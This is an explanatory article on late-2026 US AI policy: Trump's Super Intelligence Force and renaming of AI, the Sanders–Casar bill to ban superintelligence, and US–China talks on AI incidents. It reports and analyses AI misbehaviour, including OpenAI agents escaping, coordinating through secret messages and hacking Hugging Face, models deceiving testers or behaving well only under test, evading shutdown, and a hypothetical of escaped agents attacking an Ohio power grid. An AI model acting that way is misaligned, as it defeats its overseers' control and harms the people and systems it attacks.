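Trump announced the Force on Truth Social on 4 October. According to his post, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, its job is to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

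Clayton chairs the Force. He ran the SEC in Trump's first term and knows financial regulation much better than machine learning. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office and used to help run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance, the defence secretary Pete Hegseth and the treasury secretary Scott Bessent are also members. David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. None of these people is an AI researcher, as ministers rarely are, so the Force will need technical staff or will have to rely on what the companies tell it.

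Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force had adopted its charter by 15 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which relies on press reports, the charter requires members to examine biological threats and risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. They have 120 days to report to Trump on these risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation could do. The report is due in early or mid-February 2027, depending on whether the 120 days run from the announcement or the charter. The Force can then continue if necessary, or hand its work to an agency.

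One item in the charter could lead to a binding rule. The Force will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. For now it has only told them to do so. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A federal requirement would have a precedent in a 2025 California law, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

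Otherwise, officials say the Force will treat the industry as mainly responsible for managing its own risks. Clayton expects "mechanisms developed in dialogue", as in other industries, and has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

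That could mean a body with power over its members or a voluntary group that companies can leave whenever they like. American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. It can fine them or expel them from the business, and the SEC has to approve its rules. If Clayton has something like that in mind, he will need a law from Congress. A voluntary group would add little to the accord.

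Democrats in Congress doubt that the Force will produce anything lasting. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it was a public-relations exercise. By early December the Force had published no findings, though its deadline was two months away. Its main visible product was the timetable for the accord.

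### Losing the word for a future danger

Critics of the new name object that, in the words of a Tech Times UK headline, "The Term Already Means Something Else" (*Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem*, 2026). Croxton made the same point that week. If the government uses almost the same word for existing software, it becomes harder to talk about the future machine that Bostrom meant.

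"Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" differ in writing only by a space and two capital letters, and they sound the same aloud. Suppose an official tells a Senate committee that the department is buying Super Intelligence to process tax forms, and a senator asks whether superintelligence should be legal. The senator means a machine that would far outthink everyone in the room, but the official may answer about the system that processes tax forms.

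The new name can make a warning about superintelligence sound like opposition to every chatbot in government, and a report that an agency "uses SI" sound like news of a breakthrough. Campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence will now have to explain each time that they don't want to prohibit what the government calls Super Intelligence.

Defenders of the name can reply that the order defines its terms in section 3, and that "artificial intelligence" was also partly promotional from the start. Two of the scientists at the Dartmouth project, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, preferred "complex information processing", which would have been more accurate but would have attracted less funding. The companies had also stretched the meaning of "superintelligence" before Trump did, when Zuckerberg used it for an assistant in a pair of glasses.

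These are fair points, and officials can still describe the future danger in a longer phrase, such as "AI that outperforms people at everything". But people rely on short words, and few who hear a hearing or read a headline will look up section 3. The order also covers software that will never be cleverer than anyone, whereas Zuckerberg was describing something he hoped would one day be much cleverer than its user.

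The old name describes most of the government's systems more accurately than the new one, although Trump defends the change on grounds of accuracy. Every AI system is "artificial", meaning that people made it, but only a few are "super", and only at a few tasks. The order is at least easy to undo, because every federal statute on the subject still uses "artificial intelligence" and a later president could restore the term by signing a new order.

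## The bill to ban artificial superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act six days before Trump ordered his government to call AI "Super Intelligence". Sanders is an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They want prison sentences for people who build a superintelligence, so the bill needs a definition that a court can use.

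According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and MeriTalk both give 3 September, but the two men only announced the legislation that day. Sanders's office called it "forthcoming" in that day's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

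### What the Act would do

The ban would be permanent. It would cover developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds owning and funding one. The bill would also prohibit systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these characteristics as helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying one's own functions. HK01 also lists evading shutdown commands and launching unauthorised cyberattacks.

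A separate, temporary pause would apply to "advanced" AI. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The Standard adds that, during the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. This could stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a flaw, unless the law makes an exception for repairs.

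The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing anything. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, changed or disabled, and it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

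Nobody can say how long the pause would last. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and it opened within about four months, but mostly by absorbing 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire many people who can examine a frontier model, and most such people work for the companies it would regulate. The president would choose the department's secretary, and could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or, if opposed to the law, end the pause sooner by rushing out weak rules.

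Under the bill, company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Sanders and Casar compare these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. HK01 reports that other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could lose their assets and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

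The Act would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence worldwide, through international agreements, work with allies and export controls. The domestic ban would apply even if none of these were in place.

### Two definitions and four systems

The sponsors have published more than one definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, covers only a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", and does not mention easy modification. Stan describes the bill's own definition in much the same way as the September release, except that it refers to "most domains or tasks".

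Under both versions, a system also qualifies if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, even if it isn't good at most things. Applying both versions to four systems shows how much the wording matters.

| System | "Match or exceed", broad range | "Exceeds", most domains | Could disempower humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Not banned | Not banned | No |
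| Stockfish, a chess program | Not banned | Not banned | No |
| Frontier model of late 2026 | Probably banned | Uncertain | Probably not |
| Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense | Banned | Banned | Very probably |

A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but arithmetic is a single domain. Addition, square roots and logarithms could be called a range of tasks, but hardly a broad one. Few people would call a calculator AI, also. Stockfish is AI, but it only plays chess, and nobody could easily modify it to write a contract.

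Today's frontier models are harder to classify. They at least match most people at mathematics, programming, translation and general knowledge, which is a fairly broad range. The early summary, read literally, would probably ban them permanently, and the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of products that hundreds of millions of people use. Sanders and Casar are very unlikely to have intended this, since there would be little point in pausing advanced AI if the best existing systems were already illegal.

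The later wording is narrower, but it doesn't specify which humans a system has to exceed or what counts as a domain. Suppose a court listed 20 domains, and a model outperformed the average adult in 12 of them but the best specialist in only three. The model would be an illegal superintelligence if the standard were the average adult, but far short of one if it were the best specialist. The choice of domains matters just as much. A list of mostly school subjects would favour the model, while one that included running a long project or looking after a toddler would not.

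The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" also determines whether the bill bans AGI. The early wording would ban a machine exactly as good as people at everything, while the later wording would allow it unless it met the alternative test. According to BillTrack50's summary, a 2025 Senate bill on AI and national defence defines AGI as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The early summary of the Sanders bill used nearly the same words for superintelligence. Bostrom's definition requires an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, so even the later wording sets a lower threshold than his.

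No model as of late 2026 seems able to disempower humanity. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but governing people would require far more than that. However, the early summary also included "undermining" the US government, which a swarm of agents might do by damaging enough federal computer systems. The later release mentions only overthrowing the government.

Every version of the bill would ban Bostrom's kind of superintelligence, even if it did exactly what people told it. But in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar defined artificial superintelligence as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". By that definition, an obedient superintelligence would be legal. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* also left room for a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe, whereas the Act would require Congress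 to pass another law first.

For existing models, the list of precursor characteristics may matter more than the definition of superintelligence. Frontier models have already hacked into companies without permission, and researchers have caught models deceiving people in tests. If one characteristic is enough, the bill could ban a model that does either, even if it is poor at everything else. It might even ban a poker program, because bluffing deceives human opponents. The bill would probably not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, as Tom's Guide says, but how many remained legal would depend on how strictly the department read the list.

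### Why it is hard to ban a capability

AI developers have no gauge as convenient as a car's speedometer to show whether they are within the legal limit. They can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add computing power, but they are much worse at predicting which skills will appear. A company could therefore train a model for three months, honestly believing it would stay within the limit, and discover only through testing that it had built something illegal.

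The recklessness requirement would protect that company's managers from prison, since recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. But it also gives managers a reason to avoid tests that might reveal such a risk, because without the results there would be less evidence against them. This is one argument for having the department do the testing.

Test results can also go out of date, because after training people find better instructions for a model, connect it to tools, or run many copies together. A model that was legal in March could become a superintelligence in June because somebody else wrote better software around it. The words "can easily be modified" in the early summary seem aimed at this problem, but they would also make a developer responsible for modifications that nobody has thought of yet.

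Tests also become less useful as models improve. If people average 60% on an exam and the best model scores 65%, the department can tell that the model is ahead. Once several models score 99%, it can no longer tell from the exam which of them is better or how far ahead of people they are. The department would have to keep writing harder tests, and eventually it would need questions that no person can answer and a way to mark the answers.

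Finally, if the limit is "most domains", a developer could stay within it by aiming for just under half of them. Or it could build 20 specialist systems, for medicine, law and so on, and have a simple program pass each question to the right one. Each specialist would be legal by itself. The courts would have to decide whether all 20 together make one "system", though Bostrom would have called a good enough group of them a collective superintelligence.

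### Limits on computing power and on dangerous abilities

Computing power is much easier to measure, which is probably why Sanders and Casar use it for the pause. A company can calculate the total before it starts training. One chip doing 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly what a good AI chip does in practice, would take more than 300 years to reach 10^25 operations, while 10,000 such chips would take about twelve days.

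The Sanders bill would require work to stop at 10^25 operations, which is a fairly low threshold by the standards of 2026. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The EU's AI Act has the same threshold, but crossing it mostly brings duties to assess and report risks. Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold ten times higher.

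A computing threshold is a weak test because it measures what goes into a model instead of what the model can do. A very large weather model could exceed the threshold without being able to hold a conversation, while a small model trained on a large one's answers could be quite capable and stay below it. The computing needed for a given ability also falls as methods improve. If it fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations now would take about 10^23 in four years. The bill lets the secretary adjust the threshold annually, which helps, but each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under the law.

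Sanders had already proposed a cruder limit on inputs. In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Inspectors could easily spot new construction because data centres are visible from the road. But the moratorium would also affect data centres that would never be used to train a frontier model, and companies could continue to train larger models in existing ones.

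Lists of dangerous abilities come closer to what people fear, because the public cares more about whether a model helps a biology student make a virus than whether it exceeds human performance in 11 domains or nine. Several other proposals in Congress concentrate on such risks. A discussion draft from Rep. Trahan's office would regulate frontier developers using the idea of "catastrophic risk" and independent verification organisations. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for violating the act. Under either proposal, models could be examined without a court first deciding what superintelligence is.

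Such lists also have problems. The department can confirm most dangerous abilities only after training, and many of them are also useful. Software that finds security holes helps people fix them as well as exploit them, and vaccine designers need to know a lot about viruses.

Measuring computing power and testing for dangerous abilities work best together. A regulator can use computing power to choose which projects to watch before training begins, and test results to help decide what a company may release. The Sanders bill combines both methods, so its vague definition of superintelligence would cause less trouble in the department's daily work than one might expect. But the permanent ban would depend on that definition, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids.

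### Why Sanders and Casar want a ban

They mainly argue that the companies have already lost control of weaker systems. According to the release of 3 September, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet on their own in July and coordinated through tens of thousands of secret messages, one of which read "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Roll Call reported that Sanders told reporters it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders build more advanced products if they admit they are losing control. He mentioned a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic.

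These incidents are good evidence that companies can't yet contain their agents reliably. If a company fails to contain a hacking program, there is no reason to trust it with a much more intelligent system. But the incidents support the pause and the testing rules more directly than a permanent ban, since a company could learn to contain its systems.

Sanders and Casar also want to hold the companies to their own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or delay development if their models outgrew the safeguards, and the release claims that none has taken "meaningful steps" to back this up. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI paused its frontier training in August. But Anthropic weakened its promise in February, and the company itself decides when to keep it. Casar says that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments in this way, and that cutting-edge AI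 is "less regulated than the average food truck".

Sanders seems to have taken at least part of the idea for the bill from the researchers who signed the 2025 Statement. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the explanation of his March bill, already quoted the Statement's call for a prohibition. The new bill also fits his decades of attacks on the power of large companies. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a public wealth fund, and the release complains of "AI oligarchs". He might have wanted a law like this without any idea of superintelligence, but he wouldn't need to ban a machine that doesn't exist if he only wanted to tax or break up rich companies.

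Some employees of AI companies support the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software for Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, considers an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the present path. Both men were criticising work that pays their salaries, so their statements are harder to dismiss as advertising than a chief executive's warning. But the industry employs many thousands of people, and the views of a few are little evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

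### The case against the ban

The most common objection is that other countries would keep developing superintelligence. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Sanders responds by pointing to the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Sanders thinks America could do the same again.

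The comparison supports a treaty better than it supports this bill. Under Reagan, the United States began putting new missiles into Western Europe in 1983, and it agreed to destroy them in 1987 only when the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. The Act would stop American companies on the day it became law, whatever China did. Sanders could make a better reply, that if nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by being the first to build one. This argument works for the permanent ban but less well for the pause, which would also stop ordinary, controllable models that are useful to an economy or an army.

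Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research, improve productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and says he is excited about medical breakthroughs too. Work on narrow scientific tools could continue. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and won two of its makers a Nobel Prize, needed far less computing power than the threshold.

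Castro made his statement on 3 September, before the sponsors had released the full bill, and "banning advances in artificial intelligence" exaggerates what they propose. But the permanent ban has a drawback that Casar did not mention in his answer. If a safe superintelligence could cure a disease in five years instead of 30, people would die because of the ban. Whether the ban is justified depends on how likely a superintelligence is to be safe, and on whether a future Congress would lift the ban if the evidence changed.

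Someone wary of government power could also object that the bill concentrates it. The secretary, who answers to the president, would decide which companies may build advanced AI and could shut their systems down. Charters might favour large companies with big legal departments. The release prohibits any "person or entity" from building superintelligence, but it doesn't mention the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, and a ban that exempted them would be the most dangerous version. Sanders can reply that a handful of executives already hold much of this power and that voters can't remove them. That is true and a good argument for public control, but it doesn't show that one cabinet secretary should have that control instead of, say, an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms.

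The last objection is that the ban would be impossible to enforce. The nuclear comparison is weak here, because a bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium, while anyone with a large enough disk can copy a finished AI model. The department could order a company to switch off a system but could not recall one that thousands of people had downloaded. But training a frontier model still takes a huge number of chips, which somebody has to install, cool and power. The penalties could also help, because an engineer who might be shut out of the industry for ten years has a reason to refuse an illegal project, and perhaps to report it. Enforcement would probably work reasonably well against large American companies for as long as frontier training needs large data centres, and much less well after that.

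### Prospects after the November elections

The bill had little chance of passing a Congress in which Republicans controlled both houses. It went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it remains. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the bill mainly as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that progressives regard the ban as a top priority for Congress and for possible Democratic presidential candidates.

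Other people who want stronger rules have not fully backed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, responded that week by calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders earlier in September to speed up other AI oversight bills.

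On 3 November the Democrats won both houses. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the House bill's original sponsors, wrote that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should be at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, doubts that all Democrats would vote for 20-year prison sentences. Landes also warns against treating the election-day votes on data centres as support for a ban. About 33 of roughly 45 restrictive local measures passed, but the voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

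Even a united party would struggle to get the Act into law, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passed. His June executive order on AI ruled out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing new models, and the charters in the Sanders bill are licences. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so the Act is very unlikely to become law before he leaves office in January 2029.

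Parts of the bill have better prospects. Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and summon executives without the president's signature. Some Republicans are already interested in a duty to report security breaches, and the Super Intelligence Force is considering one. Congress could pass such a duty as part of a larger bill that Trump wants to sign, and would not need to define superintelligence to do so.

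## The US-China dialogue: one meeting under two names

Sanders wants America to negotiate a treaty with China on superintelligence. Two days after Sanders introduced his bill, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, made a much more modest agreement that their governments would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents.

### One agreement, two texts

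The American and Chinese governments each published a list of results from Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September 2026. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the American list. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The lists agree on tariffs and giant pandas but differ on AI.

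| | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| The new name | Both leaders agreed to use it for "applicable emerging technologies" | Not mentioned |

On 26 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). That did not commit China to using the term, and two days later another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*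 (2026) reports. Trump has since said that Xi likes the new name. Xi may well have said so in private, since the compliment would have had no downside for him.

Neither list defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, has given examples of threats the talks could address. These include AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune.

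Washington and Beijing also want different outcomes from the talks. Guo said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Given these positions, the two governments can agree to little more than exchanging information.

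### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent explained what he expected from the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to share good methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to warn each other directly about serious incidents. He added that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

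Testing is a sensible subject for rivals to discuss. If American researchers find a good way to catch a model that behaves well only during tests, they lose little by explaining it to China, and everyone is safer if Chinese laboratories use it. Tests of whether a model will help with biological weapons are harder to share, because the test questions can be dangerous.

The two countries also test for different things. Since August 2023, China has required companies to assess many public chatbots and register them with the authorities, but these assessments mostly check for forbidden content, including political content. The American government relies mostly on voluntary tests, which focus on hacking, weapons and loss of control. Officials from the two countries could discuss "pre-release testing" without at first noticing that they meant different tests.

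Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. HuffPost Greece reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured guardrails at least on a minimal basis and, when asked what that meant, said they hadn't gone into definitions.

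This was still a change, because Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. But the competition over chips continued. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

It is not clear whether the dialogue has formally met. Both lists included a promise of a "next exchange", which suggests that the governments already counted an earlier conversation as an exchange, perhaps Bessent's talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit. In his November speech, Bessent said that the work had "begun" with the establishment of the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance it. The leaders discussed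 AI there, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention a session of the dialogue.

The US and China also set up a Board of Trade this year. China's commerce ministry announced that the board had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Confirming a first session of the AI dialogue would need a similar announcement, with a date and preferably a list of attendees.

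### What the leaders said about war

The most substantial result reported from Shenzhen is an agreement between Trump and Xi that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), and added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives another version from the same interview, in which no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

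These versions differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover a program that picks targets for a single drone, while "major" operations might not. None specifies how involved the human has to be. For example, an officer with eight seconds to approve a list of 40 targets would be involved but would hardly be making the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA, a US government-funded broadcaster, that without clear limits commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that China's army wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies. That aim gives the army a reason to limit the time a human spends on each decision.

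VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. That week, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, did issue a written joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". When Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included this in their published accounts.

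The new understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but for now the only evidence for it is one American official's description of a private conversation. Bessent had no obvious reason to invent it, and it fits what Xi says in public. It also requires little of the Pentagon, whose policy on autonomous weapons already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

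### AI as a technology to spread

Chinese government plans mostly focus on using AI throughout the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The policy's targets, which China could meet without having the world's most capable model, are for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

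China's 2017 AI plan is more competitive. Its goal is to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But Chinese leaders usually talk about AI as an industry, and a country can lead an industry without permanently dominating its rivals.

They do sometimes mention something that could be AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, told officials to pay attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to guard against its risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. China's leaders were therefore using an ambiguous term three years before Trump chose one.

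### Loss of control, in official language and in the laboratories

Xi's line about human control was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, so the line was not written for Trump. Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports that he made the same point at the White House in September.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire resources for itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Most of these dangers resemble the ones Bostrom describes, though self-awareness is closer to Skynet in the *Terminator* films. A 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. The framework is guidance rather than law, and most of it deals with more ordinary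 problems such as leaked data and biased results.

"Human control" can also have a political meaning in China. The Communist Party wants to control what chatbots tell people, and an official who promises "controllable" AI may be thinking about censorship as well as runaway machines. Foreigners who fear superintelligence may overestimate how much the phrase reflects the same fear.

Several prominent Chinese scientists are more explicit. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned the UN Security Council about human extinction from AI in July 2023. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, met Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio in Beijing in March 2024. They issued a joint statement saying that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, which would rule out an unauthorised intelligence explosion.

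Nobody outside the leadership knows how much influence these scientists have. In June 2024 Xi wrote Yao a warm letter, and *The Economist* asked that August whether Xi was an "AI doomer". But the letter congratulated Yao on his teaching and research, so it is weak evidence that Xi shares his fears.

### Whether Beijing is racing

China specialists disagree about this, partly because they look at different evidence. In August 2025, Eric Schmidt, who had co-written the paper on deterrence by sabotage, and the technology analyst Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that China is much less concerned than Silicon Valley with building AI that surpasses people, and much more interested in using the AI it has. The Chinese government's plans support their view.

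William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think many Americans underestimate China's ambition. Their work on AI in Wuhan describes Chinese researchers pursuing general AI by routes other than ever-larger language models, such as systems that learn by acting in the physical world. If they are right, an observer who tracks only chips and chatbots could miss part of the effort. Chinese companies also have ambitions that the national plans don't mention. DeepSeek's founder says his goal is AGI, and Alibaba is spending heavily on what it calls artificial superintelligence.

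China's purchases of American chips are better evidence of its intentions than its speeches. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the contest by 2028 would probably want every good chip it could get, while one that expected a longer contest might well accept a slower start to avoid depending on America. The low orders are therefore evidence against a Chinese sprint to superintelligence, but they don't show that China has no interest in it.

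Chinese diplomats deny wanting to dominate anyone. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports Xi's view that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejected "unilateral absolute advantage" when speaking about relations in general, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article in a Chinese-sponsored Los Angeles Times supplement. These statements are weak evidence either way, because a government that was secretly racing would say the same things.

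On the public evidence, China wants to be a leading AI power and lets its companies aim for AGI, but its leaders don't seem to be organising the country around a race to superintelligence. A secret programme is possible, but it would need many chips and engineers, and both are scarce enough in China that rivals might notice them being diverted from other work.

### An incident on a Saturday night

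A vague word can help two governments start talking. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledged" the Chinese position on Taiwan without endorsing it, and relations improved although neither side had changed its mind. The dialogue's two names work similarly. An American official can attend to protect his country's lead and a Chinese official to prevent misuse, and neither has to say whether superintelligence is near. The disadvantage is that the people operating the incident channel may have to work out quickly what the vague terms mean.

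Suppose a logistics company in Hangzhou uses AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own network. The agents run on a two-year-old model that anyone can download. One night, several hundred of them escape onto rented servers and start breaking into the control systems of a power company in Ohio. None is better than a competent human hacker. By midnight the logistics company has told the Chinese government what happened, but the engineers in Ohio can see only that the attack is coming from China.

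If the channel covers all AI, as Beijing's name for it suggests, the agents qualify, as they do under the temporary definition in Trump's renaming order. Beijing can call Washington, explain that the Chinese army isn't involved, and send a list of the servers. But a spam filter that deletes a tax office's email also qualifies under this reading. The officials on duty would need a rule about how serious an incident has to be, and neither government has published one.

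The American list could also be read more narrowly. It applies the new name to "applicable emerging technologies", which might mean only the most advanced systems. An official in Beijing who didn't want to embarrass a Chinese company could then decide that a mediocre old model doesn't count, and not call. American officials, having heard nothing, might conclude that the Chinese state was attacking an American power grid. And if "SI" meant superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, neither government would use the channel until one existed, and a call might then be too late to help. Anews does explain Bessent's "SI" to its readers as "superintelligence".

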